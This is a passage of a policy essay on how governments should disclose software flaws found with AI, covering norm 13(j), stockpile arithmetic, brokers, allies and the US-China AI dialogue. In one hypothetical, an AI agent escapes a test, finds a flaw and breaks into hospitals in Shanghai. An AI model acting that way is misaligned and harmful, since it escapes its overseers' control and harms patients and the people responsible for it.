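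One reader of Schneier's blog objected that the article offers little on how to solve the problem. Another wrote that it gives defenders 12 to 24 months without explaining where the figure comes from. Project Glasswing's backlog suggests that Hathaway is right to emphasise repair. But a government could join an effort like this, pass on every flaw others reported to it, and still keep secret all the flaws its own agencies found. Hathaway discusses the tension between offensive and defensive interests, but the abstract proposes no rule to settle it.

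The security company Rapid7 presented a policy paper to the White House in June and summarised it in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026). The company wants the government to update the VEP, AI laboratories to describe their models' hacking abilities in a standard way, and countries to coordinate better. It also wants every flaw found by AI to come with guidance on whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Rapid7 sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and would gain from better data.

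Some American proposals deal only with record-keeping. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to the CVE system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which they wrote in response to a request from the US standards agency.

| Proposal | Level | Treatment of flaws a government finds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Healey and Daniel | National (US) | Change the process for keeping them |
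| Rapid7 | Mainly national (US) | Update the VEP |
| Leiserson and colleagues | National (US) | Not the subject |
| Hathaway | National and international | Discusses the conflict of interests, asks for coordination |
| Costa Rica and Italy at the UN | International | Not mentioned |

The proposals that deal directly with a government's own finds are thus national, while the international ones mostly concern flaws that other people report.

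### An extension of norm 13(j), clause by clause

A commitment that joined the two would need much more precise wording than norm 13(j). The clauses in the right-hand column below are illustrations based on what companies and governments already do, and no state has proposed them.

| Clause | Norm 13(j) | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Whose finds | Unspecified, in practice those of researchers and companies | Those of any state body that looks for flaws, and of anyone it pays or directs |
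| Which flaws | ICT vulnerabilities in general | All flaws, whether or not AI found them |
| Recipient | Unspecified | The maker or maintainer |
| Deadline | None | 7 days for a flaw that lets strangers in from the internet, at most 90 for others |
| Use before the patch | Not addressed | None, unless an exception applies |
| Exceptions | Not addressed | A named target, approval by a minister, and an end date |
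| Publication | Information on available remedies | Yearly totals, and a hash of each flaw when the agency logs it |

The first clause must define which bodies count as the state. If it included every state-owned company, it would cover far more of China's software industry than of America's, and China could fairly object. A definition based on purpose would avoid this by covering any body that looks for flaws to use in intelligence, military or police work, whoever owns it. State universities and telephone companies would be left to follow ordinary coordinated disclosure.

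### What counts as an AI-discovered flaw

A commitment limited to AI-discovered flaws would need to define them, and at least three definitions are plausible. The narrowest covers only flaws that an AI system finds and proves without human help. A middle definition covers any flaw where an AI system was the first to identify the faulty code, even if people then confirmed the flaw and wrote the exploit. The broadest covers any flaw where AI helped at some stage.

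Suppose an agency's analyst has a hunch about the log-in code in Gatehouse and asks a model to check how the code handles user names. The model points to the missing length check, and the analyst writes the exploit. This flaw falls outside the narrow definition and inside the broad one. It probably counts under the middle definition, but the analyst could truthfully say that the hunch came first.

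The middle definition is the closest to ordinary usage. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "AI-origin findings", which people review before anyone reports them. But in well-searched software, this definition already covers nearly every flaw found. According to Intel 471, the security firm AISLE reported that its AI system had found all 12 zero-days fixed in the January 2026 patch for the encryption library OpenSSL, and 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers in 2025. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg lists AI code analysers and AI review bots among the routine checks for curl, the data-transfer program he maintains, which has many billions of installations. For a program like curl, the label "found with AI" is becoming almost uninformative.

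Limiting the commitment to flaws found by AI would therefore exempt few flaws in such programs. But it would give agencies an excuse to keep any flaw they wanted, because nobody outside the agency can see whether a person or a model found it first.

There are still reasonable arguments for limiting the commitment to flaws found by AI. Others are more likely to rediscover a flaw that a model can find, so keeping it secret is riskier than keeping one that took an expert analyst a year to find. Agencies might also accept a rule that covers only AI-found flaws when they would refuse one that covers every flaw they hold.

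A different test would preserve most of that argument. The duty to report a flaw could depend on whether a model that anyone can buy or download finds it when run over the program, rather than on how the agency found it. The agency would report every flaw such a model could find, including those its analysts had found by hand. It would repeat the test as models improved, and so would report more flaws over time. The rule would have to fix the number of attempts, because a model's results vary from one scan to the next. The agency would also need to run the test on its own machines, or scan many programs at once, so that an AI company couldn't tell which program interested it. Outsiders could repeat the test once a flaw became public, but they could not check who had noticed the flaw first.

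That test is also an illustration, and a rule covering all flaws would be simpler. The test may be the better choice if states want an agreement that lets agencies withhold the flaws that were hardest to find.

### Who gets the report

Flaws have to be reported to the product's maker, which is awkward when the maker must pass them on to its government. If an American agency reported a router flaw to the Chinese company that made the router, the company would have to tell the Chinese government within two days, whereas Microsoft would have no such duty if a Chinese agency reported a Windows flaw to it. American officials would understandably refuse to report on these terms unless the ban on using unpatched flaws also covered those that a state receives through its own reporting laws.

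China's limits on sharing details abroad would also make shared components harder to fix. A Chinese finder could tell the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, but apparently could not tell a foreign coordinator or the hundreds of foreign firms that build Log4j into their products and need time to prepare their own updates. China would have to change that rule or at least make an exception.

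The report also has to be usable. Stenberg finds that AI-generated reports are now mostly good, but they are easy to produce, take hours or days each to assess and rarely contain a fix. Models are good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. A maintainer who gets 100 such reports from a foreign government is not obviously better off. The clause could require the agency to reproduce each flaw before reporting it, explain how an attacker would reach it, as Rapid7 suggests, and attach a draft patch. An agency that has written an exploit for Gatehouse has already done most of this work.

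### When the clock starts

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* cites recent tests that treat detecting a flaw, demonstrating an attack, reproducing it and patching it as separate abilities. A disclosure deadline has to start at one of these steps. If it started at detection, an agency would have to report to software makers thousands of candidates that might be false alarms. If it started when the agency confirmed the flaw, the agency could put off confirming it. Starting the deadline at confirmation or at the first work on an exploit, whichever comes first, would remove most of the benefit of waiting, since an agency can hardly use Gatehouse without having written the exploit.

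The deadline should apply to the government's report, not to the maker's patch. Oracle, for example, releases security patches every quarter, so a flaw reported the day after one release might wait three months for a fix. Users are struggling too, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists some of the signs. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found. In November, outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations suggested that hurried patching was causing failures.

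An agreement that forced makers to patch faster could make that worse, but requiring governments to report sooner would not, provided they let maintainers set the pace for minor flaws. The table's 90-day limit allows for this.

### What a government would publish

Yearly totals would have to be more informative than the single number the US government released for 2023. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* cites research on disclosure showing the need to measure separately whether a report arrived, whether the maker acknowledged it, whether the maker accepted it as real and whether anyone fixed the flaw. A government that sent 1,000 reports to dead addresses could publish a large total even though those reports led to no fixes.

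Other states could not work out these figures from public databases. In Mosk's data, the independent database VulDB issued 44% of the CVE numbers for Chinese firms' products, on behalf of researchers. Chinese entries without a CVE number appeared in irregular batches. Reports that governments make through intermediaries, to hide their interest in a product, would be equally hard to count. Each state would therefore have to publish its own totals by an agreed method, alongside the hashes.

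### Four designs and the stockpiles they allow

The clause on exceptions largely determines how many flaws a state can keep. Suppose a state finds 100 flaws a month. It reports 95 of them at once and keeps five, each for at most a year. Once the rule has been running for a year, the state adds five flaws to its stock every month and reports five old ones, so at any time it holds

5 flaws a month × 12 months = 60 flaws.

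The stock is the number of flaws found each month, times the share kept, times the number of months they can be kept. Shortening the limit from twelve months to three would reduce the stock to 15. If better models raised the state's finds to 3,000 a month, the twelve-month limit would allow a stock of 1,800, even though the state would still report 95% of the flaws it found.

The table applies the example to four designs. All the numbers are illustrative.

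| Design | Origin | Flaws kept on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Microsoft's treaty proposal of 2017 | 0 |
| A presumption of disclosure with exceptions (5% kept, no end date) | The Global Commission's norm of 2018, and in broad terms the US and British processes | Grows by up to 60 a year |
| A time limit (5% kept for at most a year) | Illustration | 60 |
| Protected classes (as above, but with no exceptions for open-source and hospital software) | Illustration | 36, if those classes are 40% of finds |

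Full disclosure is the easiest proposal to explain but the least likely to win support, because agencies would lose the intelligence that depends on unreported flaws. The state would still hold flaws it had not yet reported. It would have about 23 at any time if it took seven days to report each one, and about 300 if it took 90 days, which is five times the 60 that the time limit allows it to keep. Unless the agreement bars agencies from using flaws before reporting them, the number waiting to be reported matters more than the exceptions do.

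Some governments already have a presumption of disclosure, so it is the easiest design to sign. Without an end date, however, flaws that a government keeps secret pile up until someone else finds and reports them or the software changes. The stock would level off at around 170 flaws if others found and reported 30% of it each year, or at about 1,000 at the 5.7% rate that RAND measured in 2017. The yearly reviews in the American and British processes could reduce these numbers, but reviewers can renew a decision to keep a flaw secret as often as they like.

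The time limit accepts that agencies have good reasons to keep some flaws but requires them to disclose each one eventually. If the NSA had been under a one-year limit when it was using EternalBlue in early 2012, Microsoft would have learned of the flaw by early 2013, years before it did. Others could still find some of the kept flaws within a year. At a rediscovery rate of 15 to 30% a year, someone else would already know of roughly five to ten of the 60, though probably fewer if the agency kept those that were hardest to find.

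Agencies would object that some operations take longer than a year, as patient operations against the most careful targets do. A government could answer this objection by allowing one renewal, which would raise the maximum stock in the example to 120 if the agency used it for every flaw. An end date could also encourage an agency to use a flaw more aggressively in the final weeks.

Protected classes have the best chance at the UN, because states have already agreed norms on critical infrastructure and will discuss it in December. South Africa and Malawi asked the thematic groups to concentrate on those norms. The classes are hard to define, however. Hospitals run Windows, but so do the foreign ministries whose communications agencies want to read. Gatehouse is used by hospitals, town councils and perhaps ministries. Almost every commercial product contains open-source components, so a strict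 rule for open-source code would cover much of what an agency finds. If the rule were limited to software made only for hospitals, it would cover little that an agency wants.

The most promising combination seems to be a time limit for reporting every flaw, with a much shorter limit for software that hospitals and utilities depend on. This avoids an argument over whether Windows is hospital software, since the agency would have to report the flaw either way and the answer would change only how soon. In the example, the state would send software makers about 1,200 reports a year. That is about 30 times as many as the US government disclosed in 2023, but only about 1% of the vulnerabilities that became public in 2026.

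### Relabelling

An agency that wanted to keep Gatehouse could try to argue that the commitment did not cover it. Under a rule for AI-discovered flaws, it could credit an analyst with the discovery. Under protected classes, it could call Gatehouse general office software. Under a presumption with exceptions, it could claim an exception without relabeling anything. Full disclosure and a general time limit are harder to avoid, but an agency could still call the missing length check a configuration problem or leave Gatehouse among its unconfirmed candidates.

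A percentage limit has the same weakness as the NSA's 91%, because an agency can pad its count with trivial finds. Under a 5% limit, it can keep 100 valuable flaws by reporting 1,900 others, which a model can find. A fixed cap, such as 60 flaws at a time, would prevent this. It would also stop the permitted stock from growing as models improved, although the agency would keep the 60 most dangerous flaws it had.

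### Brokers

The commitment would have to cover any flaw that a state body has paid to use, so that the government must either obtain the details from the seller or stop buying. If it covered only the flaws that a state finds, the agency could buy Gatehouse from a broker instead. Extending it to every flaw the state "knows of" would still allow what the FBI did in 2016, when it paid to use a method and never learned the details.

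An agency could also evade a time limit by letting its contract for Gatehouse lapse after 11 months, buying the flaw again from another broker, and claiming a new year. To prevent that, the limit for each flaw should run from the date any part of the government first acquires it and never restart. Police forces would find this clause the hardest to accept, since they depend on commercial tools far more than the NSA does.

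Brokers could also move their business to governments outside the agreement, but this is a bigger problem for a national reform, because each large buyer that joins an international agreement leaves fewer customers who will pay for secrecy.

### Contractors and allies

The simplest case is a contractor that searches for flaws on an agency's instructions. The 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission attribute to a state what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and a commitment could use the same test. That test would be harder to apply to a firm that searches at its own expense and sells only to one government, so the clause should also cover anyone the state pays.

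Allies are a more serious problem. The American and British processes make exceptions for flaws that involve a foreign partner. If five allies each had a one-year limit, they could keep Gatehouse for five years by passing it from one to the next. An ally that had not joined could hold it indefinitely and use it in operations at the members' request. National reform cannot really fix this, because a government that disclosed its partners' secrets without their consent would soon stop receiving any.

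An agreement among the allies could fix it by giving each flaw a single clock that starts when the first member finds it. This may be the best argument for an international commitment over a series of national ones. It does not depend on rivals reciprocating, so the Five Eyes countries could begin by themselves.

### What happens when someone is caught

None of the four designs would reveal a flaw that an agency never logged. Some hidden flaws still come to light when a victim captures an exploit or an insider leaks a file. The designs differ in what a government could then say in its defence.

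Suppose the maker of Gatehouse patches the flaw in September 2028. A security firm then finds, in a ministry's old logs, that an intruder used the flaw in March 2027, and other evidence ties the intruder to a state. If the commitment covered only AI-discovered flaws, the state could reply that a person had found this one. If the commitment were a presumption of disclosure, the state could reply that it had weighed the matter and made an exception. Neither reply would work under a one-year limit, because the state had the flaw for at least 18 months and never reported it. The accusers would still have to prove that the intruder worked for the state, which governments usually deny.

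## The US-China AI dialogue and shared disclosure as a confidence-building measure

A disclosure deadline shared by the Five Eyes countries would still leave China free to keep secret every vulnerability it finds. In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, so their dialogue is an obvious place to discuss disclosure. There is no public sign that they have discussed it.

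### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks on AI did not continue.

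President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the US-China talks on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. They took four months to start.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump and President Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI |
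| 20 September | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discuss AI in New York, and the United States proposes notices of AI incidents |
| 23–25 September | During Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agree on a dialogue, a next round by November and an incident channel |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

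China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent's proposed notices would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how they would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Both governments then announced the dialogue and its November deadline, China through Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026) and the White House in a statement covered by Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

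It is unclear whether officials met by that deadline. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had announced no separate date, and the main accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not mention a session of officials. The presidents did discuss AI. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions it only twice: Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump named superintelligence, along with agriculture and energy, as areas for more cooperation between the two countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Bessent said afterwards that the presidents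 had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What was on the agenda

Neither government has publicly listed vulnerability disclosure as a topic. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that in September Bessent named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace, as topics. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November he added methods for testing models and the alert channel. China's statements have been more general. Officials may have discussed vulnerabilities in private.

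The two countries would rarely learn of a vulnerability through the incident channel in time to prevent an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test, finds the Gatehouse flaw and uses it to break into hospitals in Shanghai. That would presumably count as a serious incident, and a useful warning would have to include how the agent got in, so China would learn of the flaw. But if the same model found Gatehouse in a supervised test and an agency kept the result secret, there would be no incident to report.

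Even for incidents, the channel is still mostly an idea. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or how the recipient should respond. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

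A Chinese scholar, Xiao (2026), has come closest to putting vulnerabilities on the agenda. The article *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* lists "AI vulnerability notification" among the subjects for which the two governments could develop communication mechanisms. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does not define the phrase, which could mean flaws that AI finds in ordinary software or flaws in the AI systems themselves.

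One of Xiao's examples is of the second kind. A Chinese vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao presents this as part of a cycle of mutual suspicion, alongside American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment. A government that publishes a flaw in a rival's product as an accusation may still get the flaw fixed, but it does not build confidence.

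### Modest exchanges or firmer commitments

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings, a Washington research institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for a modest dialogue in which specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. Their example is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

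Disclosure could work in the same way. The two governments could announce on the same day that each will report flaws in hospital software within 30 days, whether or not the other does, because each wants to protect its own hospitals.

Other writers want more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, who would seek some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes the governments can define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations. *Before parity*, an essay written before the May summit, proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model is far more capable than existing ones. The United States would observe this period now, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead.

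A catch-up period would help only if whoever finds flaws discloses them to the people who can fix them. Project Glasswing gave American firms a similar period but left Chinese firms out. Under the essay's proposal, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the code of a few important Chinese firms in exchange for Chinese restraint. This looks unworkable because a Chinese software maker would have to open its code to an American company that has supplied the NSA, and China's rules would then require the software maker to report each flaw to a ministry within two days. On the American side, Triolo calls access for Chinese firms "politically radioactive".

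Chinese scholars mostly favour narrow, practical steps. Xiao would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would only require the two sides to accept that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other first.

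Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai insists on reciprocity. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Cai also wants the arrangements to include developing countries. For vulnerabilities, this matters for security as well as fairness, because if Washington and Beijing told only each other about Gatehouse, both would know how to break into a hospital in Nairobi before it had a patch.

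The modest approach seems right for the first few meetings, but MacCarthy and Schonander go too far in advising the parties not to aim even for shared norms. Experts from both countries helped write norm 13(j) in 2015, and their governments accepted it. Officials could therefore ask each other how they apply it to their own agencies without negotiating anything new.

The choice of officials may matter as much as the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts included and export controls excluded, but the two governments placed the dialogue inside their trade talks. Xiao had asked both sides to avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting, but the United States announced new restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent's department leads Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, so the subject is already part of his job. It is much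 less clear that a vice premier who handles trade could make commitments on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

### Disclosure as a way to build confidence

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control, because they would not limit either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

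By that standard, shared disclosure would reduce opacity only a little. If the United States reports Gatehouse, China learns that American analysts found the flaw and chose to disclose it, but nothing about the flaws they kept or how they intend to use them. The Helsinki notices of the 1970s were more informative, because a government that knew when manoeuvres would take place was less likely to mistake them for an invasion. Exchanging the rules for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose might come closer to that. The United States has published most of the charter of its equities process, while China has published no equivalent, so American officials might learn more from a Chinese document explaining who decides and on what grounds than from 100 reported flaws.

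Disclosure could still prevent accidental escalation, mainly because it leads to repairs. Suppose criminals discover Gatehouse during a crisis over Taiwan and use it to shut down several hospitals in Shanghai. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the United States and would have little time to find out who was responsible. If an American agency had reported the flaw a year earlier, most of those hospitals would probably have had the patch, and there would be fewer attacks that officials could mistake for American ones.

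The recipient can also check part of a disclosure. A Chinese engineer with the report could confirm within hours that the flaw in Gatehouse is real, whereas nobody can test a promise of restraint that quickly. But the engineer could not tell when the Americans had found the flaw, or whether they had used it to read a ministry's email for two years before reporting it.

Disclosure is stronger evidence of good intentions when a government gives up something it values. A government that reported 1,000 crashes in little-used image converters would lose nothing it wanted. Reporting the Gatehouse flaw is a large sacrifice if the agency relies on it, and the rival can roughly estimate how large because it knows which of its own ministries run the program. Disclosure can therefore be a more convincing signal than a hotline, which requires almost no sacrifice to install and which either side can ignore.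 Intelligence agencies resist disclosure because they would lose flaws they rely on.

### The OSCE's measure of 2016

Russia and the United States share a confidence-building measure on vulnerability reporting through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that does not include China. In March 2016 the OSCE's members adopted five new measures on cyber security, one of which closely follows norm 13(j). Under that measure, states would voluntarily encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies, including with industry.

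The measure went a little further than the UN norm by covering how governments would communicate. When they exchanged such information, they were to use authorised and protected channels, including contact points that an earlier set of OSCE measures had created. Russia and the United States therefore had a text about reporting, a list of officials to call and a secure way to reach them.

There is no public record of either country using these arrangements to tell the other about an unpatched flaw. Confidential exchanges may have happened, but events suggest that the measure did little to restrain anyone. When the United States accepted it, the NSA had been using EternalBlue for at least four years, and the agency continued to keep the flaw secret. The NotPetya attack, which Washington blamed on the Russian military, came fifteen months after the measure was adopted. Neither government clearly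 went against the measure's wording, because a state can encourage others to report flaws while keeping and using its own.

The OSCE's work on the measure seems to have consisted mainly of training and advice for countries that want their own disclosure policies. This helps, especially smaller states, but it does not make Russia and the United States more transparent to each other. This suggests that the incident channel between Washington and Beijing will not lead to disclosure by itself. The two governments would have to agree beforehand which flaws to report through it.

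### A thousand flaws and two searchers

What a country gives up by disclosing depends heavily on how many of its flaws the other side already has. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws in software that countries A and B both use. A finds 300 and B finds 200. If the searches are independent, B finds a fifth of all the flaws, so it should also find about a fifth of A's:

300 × 200 / 1,000 = 60.

If A reports every flaw it has found and the software makers fix them, A loses all 300, while B loses 60 and keeps the 140 that A never found. American agencies fear an outcome like this, in which one side gives up its tools and the other keeps most of its own. A still gains some protection, because B has 30% fewer ways into A's networks.

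If both countries use similar AI systems, the systems may find many of the same flaws. Suppose country A knows of 300 flaws and country B knows of 200, with 180 in common. Only 120 of A's flaws are exclusive to it, and if A discloses all 300, B is left with 20 undisclosed flaws.

| | Independent searches | Similar AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 60 | 180 |
| Found only by A | 240 | 120 |
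| Found only by B | 140 | 20 |
| B's flaws removed if A reports all 300 | 30% | 90% |
| Flaws fixed if both report everything | 440 | 320 |

Convergence makes disclosure much more attractive to A. For every ten flaws A gives up, B loses two in the first case and six in the second. A also loses less than it seems to in the second case, because B could already have used or repaired 180 of the 300 flaws.

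Nobody has published a measurement of how much the flaws found by American and Chinese searches overlap. The experiments on rediscovery suggest that the overlap depends largely on which side searches harder, and it may also depend on how the models were trained. Lim and Kok report that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of training models on the output of American ones, which China denies. If the accusation is true, the two countries' models may well find and miss more of the same flaws than independently developed models would.

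In 2023 Thomas Reinhold and colleagues proposed ExTRUST, a system that would let governments compare their vulnerability stockpiles under encryption. Each would learn only which of its flaws the other also held, and they could then report the shared ones. The idea is attractive because the agencies would lose only flaws for which the NOBUS ("nobody but us") assumption was already wrong.

However, reporting only the flaws both countries hold would suit A better than B. If A had 300 flaws, B had 200, and they reported the 180 they had in common, A would have 120 left and B 20. A would go from having one and a half times as many flaws as B to having six times as many. A country that thought it was behind might refuse for that reason alone. Matching the flaws is also technically difficult, because two analysts may describe the same one differently.

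### What a rival can infer about the flaws held back

Suppose A announces that it has reported everything. B can compare the 300 reports with its own secret list of 200 flaws and find 60 matches. From these it can estimate the total number of flaws in the software:

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch.

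B cannot tell from this calculation whether A reported every flaw it found. If A found 300 flaws and reported 150 of them chosen at random, B would expect about 30 matches, and 150 × 200 / 30 is again 1,000. B would expect the same result if A had found only 150 flaws and reported them all.

B is more likely to notice if A withholds only its most serious flaws. Suppose B's list consists of 180 ordinary flaws and 20 serious ones that, like Gatehouse, let anyone on the internet into a network. A's reports match 54 of the ordinary flaws, or 30%, and none of the serious ones. If A found and reported both kinds at the same rate, the chance of no matches among the 20 would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. B would have good reason to suspect that A was withholding serious flaws.

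But serious flaws may be harder to find. If A's search would normally catch only 10% of them, there would be a 12% chance of no matches, which is too high to support an accusation. B also could not publish its evidence without revealing that it had kept 20 serious flaws secret. And the test works only while B has an unreported stockpile to compare with A's reports, so two countries that both disclosed everything could not use it.

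### What a report gives away

A report also reveals something about the reporter's skill. If A sent 300 good reports in a week, B would learn roughly how capable A's models are and could check which of the flaws its own models had missed. B might even use reports with working exploits as training examples. For a similar reason, Singer advises that neither side use the proposed talks on testing to explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, likewise suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

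This is a minor concern for Gatehouse, because an overlong user name reveals little about anyone's methods. It matters more for an attack that combines several flaws in a new way. A government could report each flaw separately without explaining how they fit together. Makers would still have enough information to fix the flaws, though they might underestimate the urgency.

Timing is a bigger problem. If China received the details of Gatehouse directly on day 0, its agencies could tell Chinese hospitals to switch off the log-in program and then use the flaw against American hospitals until the patch came out on day 47. The United States could do the same to China. Even after the patch came out, each country could attack the other's customers who were slow to install it. A ban on using reported flaws would help if both sides kept to it, but a victim could rarely prove that the other side had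 broken it.

The example of 1,000 flaws also assumes that both countries run the same programs, which is becoming less true. China has encouraged its ministries and state companies to replace Windows and other American products with domestic ones. If an American agency reports a flaw in a program used only in China, it loses a way into Chinese systems and protects hardly anyone at home. *Before parity* suggests that China's push for homegrown software may come to look like a weakness in the AI era. A program with only Chinese users benefits less when companies and researchers elsewhere search for flaws, and few of the American firms that had Mythos would have had reason to look at it.

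Chinese and American software still share a lot of underlying code. The Chinese operating systems Kylin and openEuler use the Linux kernel, as do most American cloud servers. Both countries' products also share encryption libraries, compression tools and web components. An agreement limited to such components would avoid most of the asymmetry, since every repair would protect both sides.

### Three ways to share

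Reporting a flaw to the software's maker is usually the safest way to share it with a rival. The rival gets the patch at the same time as everyone else, including hospitals in countries outside the talks. But the report builds confidence only if the rival knows who sent it. The two governments could let makers credit them once a patch was out, as the NSA did for the Windows flaw of 2020, or each publish a list of the flaws they had reported that year. The lists would always be incomplete, because agencies would want to stay anonymous when a report might expose an operation.

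Direct exchange is faster and much riskier. It would best suit a flaw that criminals are already exploiting against power stations in both countries, when operators cannot wait for the maker to fix it. But in both countries a report to the government can reach the spy agencies, so each side should probably assume that the other's hackers will read whatever it sends. A warning without the details could still be useful. The American contact point could say, "Take Gatehouse offline tonight," and send the explanation after the patch. Naming the product might let capable analysts find the flaw themselves, but they would have to start looking while hospitals in their own country were already disconnecting the product.

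Jointly repairing shared open-source code would require the least from the agencies, because neither government would have to reveal anything from its own collection of vulnerabilities. In November 2026, open-source maintainers had more than 4,000 unpatched reports from Anthropic alone. If the two governments jointly funded enough work to double the rate from about 100 patches a month to 200, maintainers could clear that backlog in less than two years instead of nearly four. Anyone could follow the progress, because the patches are public.

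That would be a weak signal about stockpiles, since a government could pay for thousands of repairs and still keep every flaw its agencies had found. But it would make both countries safer and get their technical staff used to working together, which is roughly what MacCarthy and Schonander want from the dialogue.

Maintainers might hesitate to accept code from either government. In 2024 an engineer noticed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. A contributor had put it there after spending more than two years winning the maintainers' trust, and nobody has publicly established who that person worked for. Sanctions could also limit cooperation. Later that year the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian maintainers from its official list because of sanctions, and new American sanctions could lead it to remove Chinese contributors too. The two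 governments could avoid some of these problems by paying into a fund that the projects control, so that maintainers choose whom to hire and neither government's officials write the patches.
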